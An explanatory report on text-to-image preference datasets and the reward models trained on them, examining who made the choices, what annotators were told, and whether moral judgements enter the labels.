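# What crowd-sourced image preference datasets encode about human values

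## What are image preference datasets, and what is claimed for them?

An image preference dataset is a collection of text prompts, pictures that an image generator made from those prompts, and records of which pictures people preferred. Four large ones appeared in 2023: the Human Preference Dataset (HPD), its successor HPD v2, Pick-a-Pic, and the dataset used to train a scoring model named ImageReward. People who were making pictures for their own purposes made the choices in HPD and Pick-a-Pic, while paid, trained annotators made those in ImageReward and HPD v2. In this report, "rater" refers to members of either group.

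Researchers use these records to train reward models, which take a prompt and an image and return a score that is higher for images raters are more likely to choose. The main reward models are PickScore (trained on Pick-a-Pic), ImageReward, and the Human Preference Score, or HPS (trained on HPD). Developers use the scores to compare generators, to pick the best of many outputs, or to adjust a generator's weights so that its images score higher. Whatever influenced the raters' choices, whether taste, moral judgement or prejudice, can then influence the generator's images.

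### How a prompt becomes a picture

Most of the pictures in these datasets come from diffusion models. Such a model learns by watching pictures dissolve. In the account that *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) gives, training takes a clean image and adds a little random noise to it, over and over, until only noise remains. Each step computes a noisier image $x_t$ from the one before:

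$$x_t = \sqrt{\alpha_t}\,x_{t-1} + \sqrt{1-\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $\epsilon$ is fresh random noise, and $\alpha_t$, a number slightly below 1, sets how much is added. A neural network learns to predict the noise from the noisy image. Once trained, it generates a new image by starting from pure noise and removing a little of the noise it predicts at each of a few dozen steps.

A second network, the text encoder, turns the prompt into vectors that the denoising network receives at every step. Because the denoising network was trained on captioned pictures, these vectors shift its prediction of the image under the noise. Current models mostly work on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end, as *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) describes. They also make two predictions at each step, one with the prompt and one without,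 and exaggerate the difference by an amount set by the guidance scale.

So the picture $x_0$ depends on both the prompt $p$ and the starting noise $x_T$. *Prompt Pirates Need a Map* (2025) writes the whole procedure as a function, $x_0 = M(x_T, p)$. The same prompt with new noise produces a different picture. Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Human Preference Score v2*, observe that the starting noise strongly affects the layout of the image and that quality often varies from one draw to the next.

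The noise-prediction objective does not measure whether people like the resulting image. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *ImageReward*, list several problems with generated images: wrong numbers or attributes of objects, distorted bodies, styles that most people dislike, and toxic or biased content. Their annotators marked body problems in about 21% of images, averaged across prompt categories. Users coped by generating several images and discarding most of them.

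Older automatic measures did not track people's preferences well. One of them, the Inception Score, uses an image classifier to judge how recognisable and varied a set of pictures is. *Better Aligning Text-to-Image Models with Human Preference* (Wu, Sun and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 16.27 for the pictures users chose and 16.23 for those they passed over, a difference well within the margin of error. Another standard measure, the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), measures how closely a set of generated pictures resembles a set of real ones. *Pick-a-Pic* (Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues, 2023) compared it with human rankings of nine generator settings and found a correlation of −0.900, so FID ranked the settings almost backwards. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues suspect that the guidance scale is the cause, because high guidance gives vivid pictures, which people like but which look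 less like the reference photographs.

Image preference datasets record people's actual choices, and a score learned from those choices can help select images that people prefer. When Kirstain and colleagues used PickScore to select one of a hundred images for each prompt, human judges preferred the selected image to a random image generated from the plain prompt 71.4% of the time.

### From a choice to a number

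People rated single images on a scale in earlier datasets, whereas in preference datasets they compare images generated from the same prompt. The subject matter is therefore the same, so a liking for castles, for example, cannot decide the choice. Pick-a-Pic users choose between two images or declare a tie, HPD records one pick from up to four, and annotators for ImageReward and HPD v2 rank whole groups. A ranking breaks down into pairs (four images without ties give six), and most of the training uses these pairs.

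PickScore shows the procedure most plainly. It starts from CLIP, a model that learned from a huge, noisy collection of web images to predict which caption belongs with which image. CLIP has one encoder for text and another for images. Each returns a vector, and the vectors of a matching caption and image point in similar directions. Kirstain and colleagues take that similarity as the score:

$$s(x,y) = E_{\text{txt}}(x)\cdot E_{\text{img}}(y)\cdot T$$

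where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the image, $E_{\text{txt}}$ and $E_{\text{img}}$ the two encoders, and $T$ a learned scaling constant. Before any training on preferences, $s$ measures roughly how well a picture fits a caption. Training then bends it towards what users picked.

For each pair, the model computes scores $s_1$ and $s_2$, and a softmax function turns them into a predicted probability that the rater chose the first image:

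$$\hat p_1 = \frac{e^{s_1}}{e^{s_1}+e^{s_2}} = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_1-s_2)}}$$

The loss, the quantity that training tries to make small, compares this prediction with the recorded choice $p$, which is $[1,0]$ for the first image, $[0,1]$ for the second and $[0.5,0.5]$ for a tie:

$$L = \sum_{i=1}^{2} p_i\,(\log p_i - \log \hat p_i)$$

When the rater picked the first image, this reduces to $-\log \hat p_1$.

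Suppose the two images score 21.0 and 20.5. The difference is 0.5, $e^{0.5}$ is about 1.65, and $1.65/2.65$ is 0.62, so the model predicts a 62% chance that the rater prefers the first image. The loss is 0.47 if the rater picks the first image and 0.97 if the rater picks the second. For a tie it is only 0.03, because the scores are close. Each training step adjusts the weights to reduce the loss. After a clear choice, the push on the two scores is proportional to the probability the model gave the image the rater rejected, so a less expected choice changes the model more. Here that probability is 0.38 if the rater picks the first image and 0.62 if the rater picks the second.

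Xu and colleagues write their loss differently. With $y_w$ for the better image and $y_l$ for the worse, it is

$$L = -\log \sigma\big(f(x,y_w)-f(x,y_l)\big), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

averaged over all pairs. This is the PickScore loss again, minus the provision for ties, because a softmax over two scores is the same thing as $\sigma$ of their difference. What differs is the machinery behind $f$. ImageReward starts from BLIP, another model of images and text, which lets the text features and image features interact before a small network reduces them to one number. In Xu and colleagues' tests BLIP predicted raters' choices somewhat better than CLIP did, 65.1% against 63.0% with the full training set.

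Both losses use only the difference between two scores. Scores of 1.0 and 0.5 would give the same 62%, so a score of 21 is meaningful only when compared with the score of another image for the same prompt. The losses include the rater's choice but not the reason for it, and training strengthens whatever features of the images help to predict that choice.

A reward model reflects its pretraining data as well as its raters' choices. Kirstain and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP for less than an hour on eight GPUs, and Xu and colleagues froze 70% of BLIP's transformer layers to prevent overfitting. Much of what these scorers respond to must therefore come from the web data used to train CLIP and BLIP, so any prejudice in a scorer could come from that data or from the raters.

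*HPSv3* (Ma, Shui and colleagues, 2025) replaces CLIP with Qwen2-VL, a newer and larger vision-language model, and also estimates how uncertain each score is, but it still relies on the sigmoid of a score difference.

The LAION-Aesthetics Predictor, from the non-profit LAION, often appears alongside these scorers but is a different kind. It uses a small network on top of CLIP's image encoder to predict how people would rate an image's looks on a scale from 1 to 10. It was trained on ratings of single images and does not take the prompt as input. For that reason, *Fidelity Preference, Not Demographic Preference* (2026), an audit of four scorers, groups PickScore, ImageReward and HPS v2 together as models of human preference and treats the predictor separately.

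Taylor, Agnew and colleagues (2026) report in *The Algorithmic Gaze of Image Quality Assessment* that LAION used the aesthetic predictor to select the images on which Stability AI pre-trained the first versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion. They also report that the ratings behind the predictor came mostly from English-speaking photographers and western AI enthusiasts. The users whose choices make up the first HPD were choosing among Stable Diffusion's outputs, so one group's taste had already shaped their options. Ma and colleagues used an aesthetic predictor to select the real photographs in their dataset, keeping the top tenth of each category by aesthetic score.

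### Four things a choice might express

A rater may choose one image over another for several kinds of reasons, and researchers do not use a single set of names for them.

Raters may choose an image for its *prompt fidelity*, or how well it shows what the prompt asks for. Most papers call this text-image alignment. Xu and colleagues' guide for annotators includes the prompt "A cat dressed as Napoleon Bonaparte". If one image shows a cat in uniform and the other a man in uniform, a rater who picks the cat is choosing on prompt fidelity.

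*Image quality* is freedom from visible faults. Given one picture of Spider-Man with two legs and another with three, the rater chooses the one with two. Xu and colleagues call this "fidelity", which can be confused with the previous notion. Their definition also requires objects to be "aesthetically pleasing", so it overlaps with the next notion.

*Aesthetic appeal* is how pleasing the image looks, regardless of the prompt. If two pictures of a mountain lake are both free of flaws and match the prompt, but one has low golden light and the other a flat grey sky, preferring the golden one is a matter of taste.

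*Ethical value* is a judgement that an image is right or wrong to make or show, for example because it demeans someone. Suppose the prompt is "a street musician from Senegal", and both images are sharp, well composed and recognisably of a musician. One is a portrait, and the other exaggerates the man's features like a colonial-era caricature. A rater who rejects the second because it degrades its subject has made an ethical choice. The nearest criterion in the datasets is Xu and colleagues' *harmlessness*, which requires that images not be toxic, illegal or biased, or cause psychological discomfort. This is broader than ethical value because a good horror picture can cause discomfort without wronging anyone.

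Real pairs rarely isolate one of these. Kirstain and colleagues found that users usually prefer images generated at a guidance scale of 9 to those generated at 3. Higher guidance makes a picture more vivid and ties it more closely to the prompt, so the preference could reflect appeal, prompt fidelity, or both. Spider-Man's third leg is both a fault in the image and a failure to depict Spider-Man. In the caricature pair, a rater who found the second image degrading leaves the same record as one who found it ugly.

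### What the authors claim

Given how little a single choice reveals, it matters what the people who built the datasets believe they have captured, and their descriptions diverge.

The most modest claim comes from Wu and colleagues, who created the first HPD. Their datasheet says they made it to help research about "human aesthetic preference", and they make no claims about right and wrong. They count awkward limbs and facial expressions as aesthetic failures, so their "aesthetic" includes image quality. They also concede that the data represent the taste of a small portion of the world's people, perhaps mainly those active on the one Discord chat server from which they took the choices.

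Kirstain and colleagues also describe their model in terms of the user, writing that PickScore estimates a user's satisfaction with an image given a prompt. They make the bold claim that it is "superhuman" at predicting users' choices, with 70.5% accuracy against 68.0% for human experts. The experts were the researchers' friends and colleagues, who were guessing what strangers had wanted. The researchers warn that users' preferences may contain biases, which may show up in the data.

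In the conclusion of the HPS v2 paper, Wu and colleagues use broader language, presenting the new score as a way to bring the evaluation of image generators closer to "human values and judgments". But the paper's datasheet still gives the dataset's purpose as research about "human aesthetic preference", word for word as before.

Xu and colleagues make the strongest claims. They conclude that their work helps to align image generation with "human values and preferences", and they expect human feedback to help generated images "conform to social norms". They have better grounds for this than the others, since their list of faults to repair includes toxicity and bias, and their annotators' criteria include harmlessness. But when they discuss drawbacks, they say that a single reward model cannot represent the multiplicity of human *aesthetics*.

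Some of this language probably came from work on language models, along with the method. Xu and colleagues introduce their project by pointing to language models, which developers had steered towards "human preferences and values" by training on human feedback. Kirstain and colleagues model their loss on the one for InstructGPT, an early model of that type. The same mathematics works for images, but it would fit choices between wallpaper patterns just as well, so the word "values" applies only if the raters were judging values.

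Later users tend to describe the scores more narrowly. *Fine-tuning Flow Matching Generative Models with Intermediate Feedback* (2025) describes HPS v2 in terms of visual fidelity, text alignment and aesthetic appeal, and ImageReward in terms of alignment and image quality. Ma and colleagues, who built the successor to HPD v2, asked annotators to choose based on aesthetics, similarity to the prompt and overall coherence, and neither description includes an ethical criterion.

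Whether "values" accurately describes the data or is just a loose synonym for taste depends on why raters preferred one image to another. This is an empirical question about how much their choices reflected prompt fidelity, image quality or taste, and whether they also reflected any judgement about what ought to be shown.

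## Who made the choices, and what were they told to look for?

How researchers collected the choices gives some evidence of what people based them on. Someone picking a picture for their own use, without instructions, is doing something different from a contractor ranking a stranger's pictures according to a rulebook, although both produce similar records.

### Users choosing among their own pictures

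Wu and colleagues built the first HPD from the chat history of "dreambot", a channel on the Stable Foundation Discord server where people used Stable Diffusion by messaging a bot. A user typed a prompt, and the bot replied with several images. The user could then send one image back with the prompt to get refined versions of it. These messages followed a fixed format, so a simple program could extract each prompt, the images on offer and the image the user sent back. Wu and colleagues counted that image as preferred and the rest as not preferred, without asking anyone for a judgement.

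The dataset contains 25,205 choices among 98,807 images. These were made by 2,659 users, none of whom made more than 267 choices. Users chose from four images in 94% of cases and from two or three in the rest.

Since the users had no instructions, no researcher's idea of a good picture could sway them. But the image a user sent back for refinement was not necessarily the one they liked best. A user might pick a picture with a good composition and a mangled hand, hoping that the bot would repair the hand. The method also leaves out the worst batches, because users who disliked every image and typed a new prompt left no choice to extract.

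Kirstain and colleagues collected choices through a web app that let people generate images for free in return for their judgements. They recruited volunteers on Twitter, Facebook, Discord and Reddit, and each volunteer logged in with a Gmail or Discord account and consented to the release of the data. *Attractive Faces Skew Text-to-Image Reward Models and Leaderboards* (Mannering, Huang and Prügel-Bennett, 2026) gives the app's instruction as "Click the image you personally prefer."

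Suppose a user types "Portrait of a giant, fluffy, ninja teddy bear", one of the prompts in the dataset. The app shows two bears, and the user clicks one or declares a tie. If the user prefers the first bear, the app replaces the second with a newly generated one. The user keeps choosing until they edit or clear the prompt.

Successive records from one session are therefore not independent. If the first bear is very good, the user may choose it over each of the next five, which gives the dataset five examples with the same winner. Five users who each preferred a different bear would also produce five examples, but these would contain much more information.

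Kirstain and colleagues chose this layout after piloting two others, one with four images and one with two images but no ties. Two images with ties gave the best results for both user engagement and agreement between raters. The images came from Stable Diffusion 2.1, variants of the larger Stable Diffusion XL, and Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0, a fine-tuned version of Stable Diffusion 1.5. The app also varied the guidance scale, so the two images in a pair could come from different generators or from the same generator at different settings.

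Volunteers have little reason to be careful. The researchers banned those who judged unreasonably fast, ran several copies of the app at once or generated NSFW (sexual or violent) content. They also capped each user at 1,000 interactions, though they occasionally raised the cap.

By the time of the paper, the app had logged 968,965 rankings from 6,394 users on 66,798 prompts. PickScore's training set came from an earlier, filtered version of this data, with 583,747 examples that 4,375 users had produced from 37,523 prompts. Kirstain and colleagues don't report the users' ages, genders or countries. Judging by the recruitment channels, the users probably spent a lot of time online and were curious about image generators in early 2023, but nobody can check this from the published figures.

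### Repeated prompts

The training set averages almost 16 examples per prompt, but they are spread very unevenly. Wu and colleagues report in the HPS v2 paper that 4.7% of Pick-a-Pic's distinct prompts occur more than 50 times each, and that these prompts account for 34.9% of its examples. If those shares hold for the version used to train PickScore, fewer than 1,800 prompts account for about 204,000 of its examples.

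A model trained on the raw records would learn a lot about what people like in pictures of a few subjects. To prevent this, Kirstain and colleagues weighted each training example in inverse proportion to the frequency of its prompt. A prompt with 100 examples then counts about as much in total as a prompt with one. This should protect PickScore from the worst of the imbalance, but other researchers who train on Pick-a-Pic need to make the same correction.

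The weighting cannot make up for a lack of variety among the raters. A hundred choices on one prompt might come from a hundred people or from one person clicking for half an hour. The second case is quite possible given how the app works, and one user's taste would then look like a well-supported general preference.

Ma and colleagues report that Pick-a-Pic, ImageReward's dataset and HPD v2 often have more than 100 images per prompt. This is plausible for Pick-a-Pic but hard to reconcile with published descriptions of the other two. Xu and colleagues describe four to nine images per prompt in ImageReward's dataset, and Wu and colleagues describe four in the training set of HPD v2 and at most ten in the test set.

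### ImageReward's annotators

Xu and colleagues took their prompts and images from DiffusionDB, a public collection that other researchers had gathered from the same Discord server that supplied the first HPD. The prompts therefore reflect the interests of much the same community, but people outside it judged the images.

DiffusionDB has 1.8 million prompts, many of them near-duplicates. To get a varied sample, Xu and colleagues split the prompts into 100 sets. They used a language model to convert each prompt into a vector, then linked it to the 150 most similar prompts in its set. They picked 100 prompts from each set, one at a time, scoring each candidate by how many of its neighbours they had not yet picked. Two months of annotation on these 10,000 prompts produced 136,892 compared pairs from 8,878 valid prompts. People were the main subject of 3,360 of the prompts, far more than any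 other category except art.

A professional data annotation company supplied the annotators, 95.8% of whom had at least a college-level education. Candidates studied the guidelines and took a test. Xu and colleagues compared their answers with those of the researchers and the other annotators, and rejected candidates with low agreement. This is a sensible way to exclude careless workers, but it also excludes careful people whose taste differs from the researchers'.

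Each annotator worked through a prompt in three stages:

1. They assigned the prompt to a category and flagged problems, such as an unclear request.
2. They rated each image from 1 to 7 for prompt fidelity, for image quality and overall, and ticked boxes for specific faults such as malformed bodies or blur.
3. They ranked the images by dragging them into five slots, from best to worst, with at most two images in a slot.

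The annotation system rejected any ranking that contradicted the earlier ratings. The five slots also forced some ties. With nine images, at least four pairs must tie, so at most 32 of the 36 possible pairs have a winner.

Xu and colleagues told annotators to judge images on prompt fidelity, image quality and harmlessness. When these criteria conflicted, image quality and harmlessness usually came before prompt fidelity. Annotators could make an exception for an image that clearly matched the prompt better and was only slightly worse on the other two, as long as the fault was not in a sensitive area such as a person's body. In borderline cases, they were told to ask themselves, "Which generated images would you prefer to receive from AI painters?"

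This procedure records more about the raters' reasons than any of the others, because the ratings show whether an annotator marked an image down for matching the prompt poorly or for its faults. But the ImageReward model learns only from the rankings.

### The noodle rule

Xu and colleagues explain image quality to their annotators with three examples of mistakes. They say that Spider-Man should have two legs, a unicorn should have one horn, and people should eat noodles with utensils, not their hands.

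The first two examples concern anatomy, and the third concerns manners. A picture of someone lifting noodles with their fingers can render the hands and noodles perfectly and show nothing physically impossible. Toddlers often eat this way. The guidelines still count the image as "incorrect" in the same sense as a Spider-Man with three legs.

An annotator who follows the rule gives the image a lower quality rating. The image must also rank lower unless its other merits compensate, and every pair in which it ranks lower becomes a training example. ImageReward is then trained to give the image a lower score, and nothing in the data distinguishes a breach of table manners from a drawing error.

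A picture showing this behaviour might still be ranked lower even if the prompt asked for it. Given the prompt "a little girl eating noodles with her hands", an image that matched it would do better on prompt fidelity but worse on quality, and quality usually took priority.

Xu and colleagues may have had a more innocent reason for the rule. Image generators of that period often fused fingers with whatever they were holding, and a hand in a bowl of noodles was probably a common failure. The rule must also have had little direct effect on the scores. The five largest categories cover 8,200 of the 8,878 prompts, and Food is not one of them, so few annotators can have seen images of noodles.

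The example matters more because it could affect how annotators apply the criterion. Annotators who learn that eating noodles by hand is an image fault might reasonably count eating rice or flatbread by hand as a fault too, though hundreds of millions of people eat that way every day. Xu and colleagues do not report whether this happened. The image quality ratings could reflect local custom as well as image faults, and there is no way to separate the two in the data.

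### The contractors behind HPD v2

For HPD v2, Wu and colleagues hired 57 contractors, of whom 50 ranked images and seven checked the work. Thirty-two were women and 25 were men. Thirteen were aged 18 to 25, 37 were 25 to 35, and seven were older. Forty-two had a college education, eight had been to university, and seven had left education before college. Thirty-five worked full time.

Wu and colleagues say in a checklist attached to the paper that annotators earned 20 yuan an hour (a little under three US dollars at the time) and checkers earned 25. But in the datasheet a few pages later, they write that the annotators preferred not to disclose their pay.

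The paper's table comparing datasets lists the annotators as "Expert", while its main text calls them average annotators with no special training in art appreciation. The second description fits the hiring process better. Each candidate ranked 300 groups of images, and the checkers compared the candidate's top choices with their own. Candidates who disagreed with the checkers could still get the job if they explained their choices well, and 61% of applicants passed.

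The dataset's 798,090 pairwise choices come from about 111,500 rankings. In the training set, one annotator ranked four images for each of 107,515 prompts. Each ranking gives six pairs, for a total of 645,090. The test set has 400 prompts with nine or ten images each, and ten annotators ranked the images for every prompt, which gives another 153,000 pairs. If the 50 annotators shared the work equally, each produced more than 2,200 rankings.

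The training images came from four generators: Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 2.0, DALL·E 2 and CogView2. Wu and colleagues added images from five other generators to the test set, to see how well a reward model would work on images from generators not used in training. About a quarter of the training prompts are captions from COCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs, and the annotators also saw real photographs for these prompts.

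Wu and colleagues took the remaining prompts from DiffusionDB and had ChatGPT rewrite them. They had noticed that DiffusionDB users often used the same stock phrases. About 15% of the prompts included the name of the fantasy illustrator Greg Rutkowski, and 28.5% mentioned ArtStation, a website where artists show their work. Some prompts contained contradictory requests, such as for a Renaissance oil painting that was also hyperrealist. The researchers instructed ChatGPT to remove modifiers unrelated to the main content, including lighting, sharpness, image quality and artists' names, and to describe the rest in one sentence.

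The new prompts are easier to read but sometimes change the request. One user asked for a Star Wars portrait of the actor Robert Redford, apparently as the character Jacen Solo. ChatGPT rewrote this as a request for a digital painting of Jacen Solo and left Redford out. The generators worked from the new prompt, so their images did not have to look like Redford, and annotators could not penalise any that didn't.

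Removing the style words also meant that annotators had to use their own taste to make choices that the original prompts would have settled. If a user asks for soft evening light and one image has it, an annotator may prefer that image because it matches the prompt, but once the request is removed, the same preference can only reflect taste.

In their guidelines, Wu and colleagues asked annotators to rank images "from the perspectives of universal and personal aesthetic appeal", but did not explain what to do if the two differed. An annotator who loves garish colours, but knows that most people do not, would have no guidance on whether to rank a garish image first.

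The instructions were much more definite about conflicts between image quality and prompt fidelity. If one image was more appealing and better made, or the other was badly distorted or blurred, annotators were to rank the better-looking image higher even when the other matched the prompt more closely. In the example given for the prompt "A cat with two horns on its head", one image shows a cat with elf ears where the horns should be, and the other is blurry and structurally broken. Annotators were to put the cat with elf ears first, although it has no horns.

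Annotators should rank images by how well they match the prompt only when the images are about equally attractive. For example, if the prompt is about a mouse working as a mechanic, an annotator with no clear personal preference should choose the image that shows a mechanic.

### What HPDv3 changed

Ma and colleagues thought the earlier datasets covered too narrow a range of quality. Most of the images came from Stable Diffusion and related models, and Ma and colleagues judged the COCO photographs in HPD v2 to be of low quality. Their dataset, HPDv3, has 1.08 million images and 1.17 million pairwise choices. It adds pictures from newer generators and 57,759 high-quality photographs, which serve as an upper limit on image quality.

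The photographs came before their prompts, whereas in the other datasets somebody writes a prompt, or at least a caption, and a generator makes an image from it. Ma and colleagues filtered about five million images from the internet for looks. They trained a new aesthetic model to do this because they found that the open-source predictor was strongly biased toward oil paintings. A vision-language model then described each selected photograph, and generators made pictures from the description, so no prompt began as someone's request for an image. The photograph also has an advantage in prompt fidelity, since the prompt is a description of it.

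Between 9 and 19 annotators judged each pair. To qualify, they had to match the choices of a panel of 20 professional artists on at least 16 of 20 pairs. Ma and colleagues then trained their model only on pairs where agreement was very high. About 56% of the annotators were women, and 89% were between 18 and 40. They included students, freelancers, artists, teachers and engineers. Ma and colleagues present this mix as a good way to capture the preferences of "fashion-conscious consumers".

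Annotators were told to weigh factors including fineness of detail, artistry and aesthetics, and not to "only consider the text and image correlation". They chose quickly, averaging 9.6 and 5.7 seconds in the two comparisons for which Ma and colleagues give timings, and the fastest took less than one second. That is enough time to see which picture looks better, but hardly enough to check a long prompt against two images.

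HPDv3 also includes 331,955 images from Midjourney, a commercial image generator popular with artists. Users made these images for themselves on Discord and selected the ones they liked, so this part of the dataset resembles the first HPD more than it does HPD v2.

| Dataset | Who wrote the prompts | Source of the images | Who chose | Task and instruction | Size |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HPD (first version) | The raters | Stable Diffusion | 2,659 Discord users | Send one image back for refinement; no instruction | 25,205 choices |
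| Pick-a-Pic | The raters | Stable Diffusion 2.1, Stable Diffusion XL variants, Dreamlike Photoreal 2.0 | 6,394 volunteers | Click the image "you personally prefer", or declare a tie | 968,965 choices; 583,747 in PickScore's training set |
| ImageReward | DiffusionDB users | DiffusionDB | Trained annotators from a data company | Rate, then rank four to nine images on prompt fidelity, image quality and harmlessness | 136,892 pairs from 8,878 prompts |
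| HPD v2 | DiffusionDB users, with rewriting by ChatGPT; COCO caption writers | Nine generators, COCO photographs | 57 contractors | Rank images by "universal and personal aesthetic appeal"; quality before prompt fidelity | 798,090 pairs |
| HPDv3 | DiffusionDB and Midjourney users, COCO caption writers, a captioning model | 16 generators, Midjourney, 57,759 selected photographs | Nine to 19 annotators per pair; Midjourney users | Choose one of two images on detail, artistry, aesthetics and other qualities | 1.17 million pairs |

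### What a user knows and a contractor does not

Kirstain and colleagues argue that only the person who wrote a prompt can really judge the result. Users have an idea for a picture, perhaps a vague one, and the prompt expresses part of it. Someone who types "a panda bear as a mad scientist" may be imagining a cartoon for a child's birthday card. If the app returns a brooding, beautifully lit panda and a cheerful one, the user will choose the cheerful one, but a contractor who doesn't know about the birthday might well prefer the brooding one.

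Some evidence suggests that outsiders have trouble recovering these intentions. When Wu and colleagues asked people to guess which image a Discord user had sent back, the guesses were right 42.0% of the time, against 26.1% for random guessing. Differences in taste could also explain the wrong guesses, however. The guessers might have disagreed with the users just as often if they had known exactly what the users were after.

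Like the outsider, a reward model receives the prompt and the image but no account of what the user had in mind. A choice that makes sense for a birthday card looks like noise in the training data or, worse, like evidence that people in general prefer cheerful pandas. Contractors' choices depend on information that the model also has, which should make them easier to learn from, but they are weaker evidence of whether anyone got the picture they wanted.

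The ImageReward annotators and the HPD v2 contractors worked from machine translations of the prompts. Xu and colleagues told annotators who did not recognise a Western cultural reference or an artist's style to search for it online, or to ignore it if it made no difference to the scoring. Wu and colleagues warned that the translation could garble proper names. An annotator who has never heard of René Magritte can judge whether a picture is attractive and free of faults much more easily than whether it is in Magritte's style. These difficulties probably shift the choices further towards looks than the guidelines require.

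Paid annotation also brings the researchers' own preferences into the data. When an annotator ranks the cat with elf ears above the blurry cat with horns, the choice may express the annotator's opinion, or the annotator may just be following instructions. If HPS v2 scores an attractive image above one that is more faithful to the prompt, people may really prefer it, or the model may have learned a rule that a few researchers wrote in 2023. Pick-a-Pic's users had no such rule and decided for themselves how to weigh attractiveness against faithfulness. Even much less detailed instructions can affect people's choices. In an experiment with pictures of faces, Mannering and colleagues found that people favoured attractive faces more strongly when asked for their aesthetic preference than when asked about quality.

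Wu and colleagues argue that using contractors is more transparent, because they can describe the people they hired, whereas the anonymity of the internet makes it hard to analyse the biases of Discord users and app volunteers. This is an advantage, but they did not record which annotator made which choice. Readers therefore know that 32 of the contractors were women but cannot find out whether the women chose differently from the men. By contrast, Pick-a-Pic's anonymised user IDs let researchers compare one user's choices with another's, but give no indication of who either user is.

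An experiment by Ma and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much these differences matter. They trained the same type of model separately on HPD v2, ImageReward's dataset and Pick-a-Pic, and tested each version on all three. On Pick-a-Pic's test choices, the version trained on Pick-a-Pic was right 70.6% of the time, and the other two were each right 64.4%. On ImageReward's test choices, the version trained on ImageReward's data was right 65.5% of the time, compared with 62.6% for the version trained on HPD v2 and 61.0% for the one trained on Pick-a-Pic. On HPD v2's test choices, all three scored between 80% and 82.3%.

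The datasets have much in common. Training on a dataset's own choices helped most for Pick-a-Pic, where it added about six percentage points. This is consistent with users and annotators judging differently but does not prove it, because the datasets also differ in their prompts and generators. The close results on HPD v2 may come from its test set, which often pairs a strong generator with a much weaker one, so almost any sensible scorer picks the same winner.

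Ma and colleagues combined these sources to train the final version of HPSv3. Its 1.5 million training pairs include 350,000 from Pick-a-Pic, 250,000 from HPD v2, 120,000 from ImageReward's dataset, 150,000 from Midjourney users and 652,000 from the team's own annotators. About a third of the pairs record what people wanted for themselves, and the rest record what paid annotators chose under three different sets of instructions. The training loss does not distinguish between these kinds of preference.

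## Does any moral judgement reach the labels?

A moral judgement enters the data only if a rater sees two images for the same prompt, finds one morally worse to make or show, and chooses the other for that reason. Researchers influence each of these steps by filtering the prompts, writing the instructions and choosing which images to pair.

### Filtering before the choice

Kirstain and colleagues gave the Pick-a-Pic app a list of NSFW phrases to stop users from generating harmful content. When they prepared the dataset, they removed prompts containing those phrases and filtered out banned users, which presumably also removed some harmless choices. They acknowledge that some NSFW prompts and images remain.

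Wu and colleagues screened the DiffusionDB prompts for HPD v2 twice. They first removed prompts that scored above 0.4 on Detoxify, an open-source program that rates how offensive a text is. They then ran the rest through the stricter safety checker of DALL·E 2, OpenAI's image generator, so OpenAI's standards for acceptable requests helped determine which pictures the contractors ranked. ChatGPT's rewriting also left far fewer prompts with high NSFW scores, although the researchers had asked it only to remove stylistic wording.

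These filters screen the text of a prompt before anyone compares its images. Suppose a user asks for a battlefield covered with corpses. One image shows a mutilated face in close-up, and the other shows the field from far away. A rater who chooses the distant view because they find the close-up indecent has expressed a moral preference that a reward model could learn from. But if the filter catches the word "corpses", the rater never gets to choose.

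The filter reflects the developers' moral judgement, but the reward model never learns it. Training lowers an image's score when a rater has preferred another image to it, so leaving a gruesome picture out of the dataset doesn't lower its score. PickScore's rating of such a picture will depend on what CLIP learned from the web and what users liked in other pictures. If PickScore has learned to favour sharp detail and dramatic light, it might rate a picture of a mutilated face highly.

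Developers still have good reasons to filter images. They release the images to the public, some of the images might be illegal, and paid annotators have to look at whatever stays in. But filtering also removes the comparisons most likely to show what raters find unacceptable.

Another reason to expect few moral objections in Pick-a-Pic is that the person choosing between the images also wrote the prompt. Someone who asks for a picture mocking an ethnic group is unlikely to reject an image for being too insulting, and may well prefer the more insulting one. An annotator who didn't write the prompt would be more likely to object, but the HPD v2 guidelines, written for such annotators, cover aesthetic appeal, image quality and prompt fidelity, and do not mention harm.

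### What the phrase list missed

A phrase list can detect only what users type. In *Is What You Ask For What You Get?*, Abdel Magid, Pan and colleagues (2024) looked instead at the images that Pick-a-Pic users had chosen. They drew ten random samples of 1,000 records from the training set and kept the preferred image from each record, or one of the two at random if the user had declared a tie. An object detector then labelled what each image appeared to contain. They counted the labels that occurred together, and when a combination looked worrying, they located the objects in the images and read the images' prompts.

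They found child sexual abuse material, pornography, and sexualised images of women, girls and children. None of their example prompts explicitly asked for such content. They sent the record IDs to the dataset's creators, who responded promptly and took the dataset offline.

Some users may have worded their prompts to get around the list of forbidden phrases. But an image generator can also add sexual content to an innocent request, which no such list can prevent. The samples covered at most 10,000 records, under 2% of the data used to train PickScore, so the full dataset probably contained more of this material.

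Abdel Magid and colleagues stress that users chose these images, so training on the records would reward a generator for producing similar ones. That is true whatever the users were thinking, but it is harder to say what the choices reveal about them. The audit covered only preferred images, so it does not show whether the rejected ones were better. The app also had no button for rejecting both images, so someone shown two objectionable ones could declare a tie, pick the less objectionable one, or abandon the prompt. If they picked one, the dataset recorded a win for an objectionable image. Because the audit drew at random from ties, a few of its "preferred" images may come from users who preferred neither.

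### ImageReward's rules on harm

Among the main datasets, only ImageReward included harm in its guidelines for raters. Under Xu and colleagues' very broad definition of harmlessness, images should not cause physical, psychological or social harm to people, damage property or the environment, or harm institutions that people depend on. This reads like a list written for chatbots, since an image is unlikely to damage property. The examples are more relevant to images and include pornography, violence and the denigration of particular groups.

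Xu and colleagues put harmlessness before prompt fidelity. If one image matches the prompt better but is also more toxic, the less toxic image should rank higher because, they write, "we regard toxicity as a more unacceptable property". This is still the researchers' judgement, but unlike a filter, it enters the training data through the rankings.

When two images match the prompt equally well but are harmful in different ways, annotators should rank the one more likely to harm users lower, or mark a tie if they cannot tell. Harmlessness and image quality have equal standing, and the written rules do not cover conflicts between them, so an annotator has no rule for choosing between a beautifully made racist caricature and a clumsy but respectful portrait.

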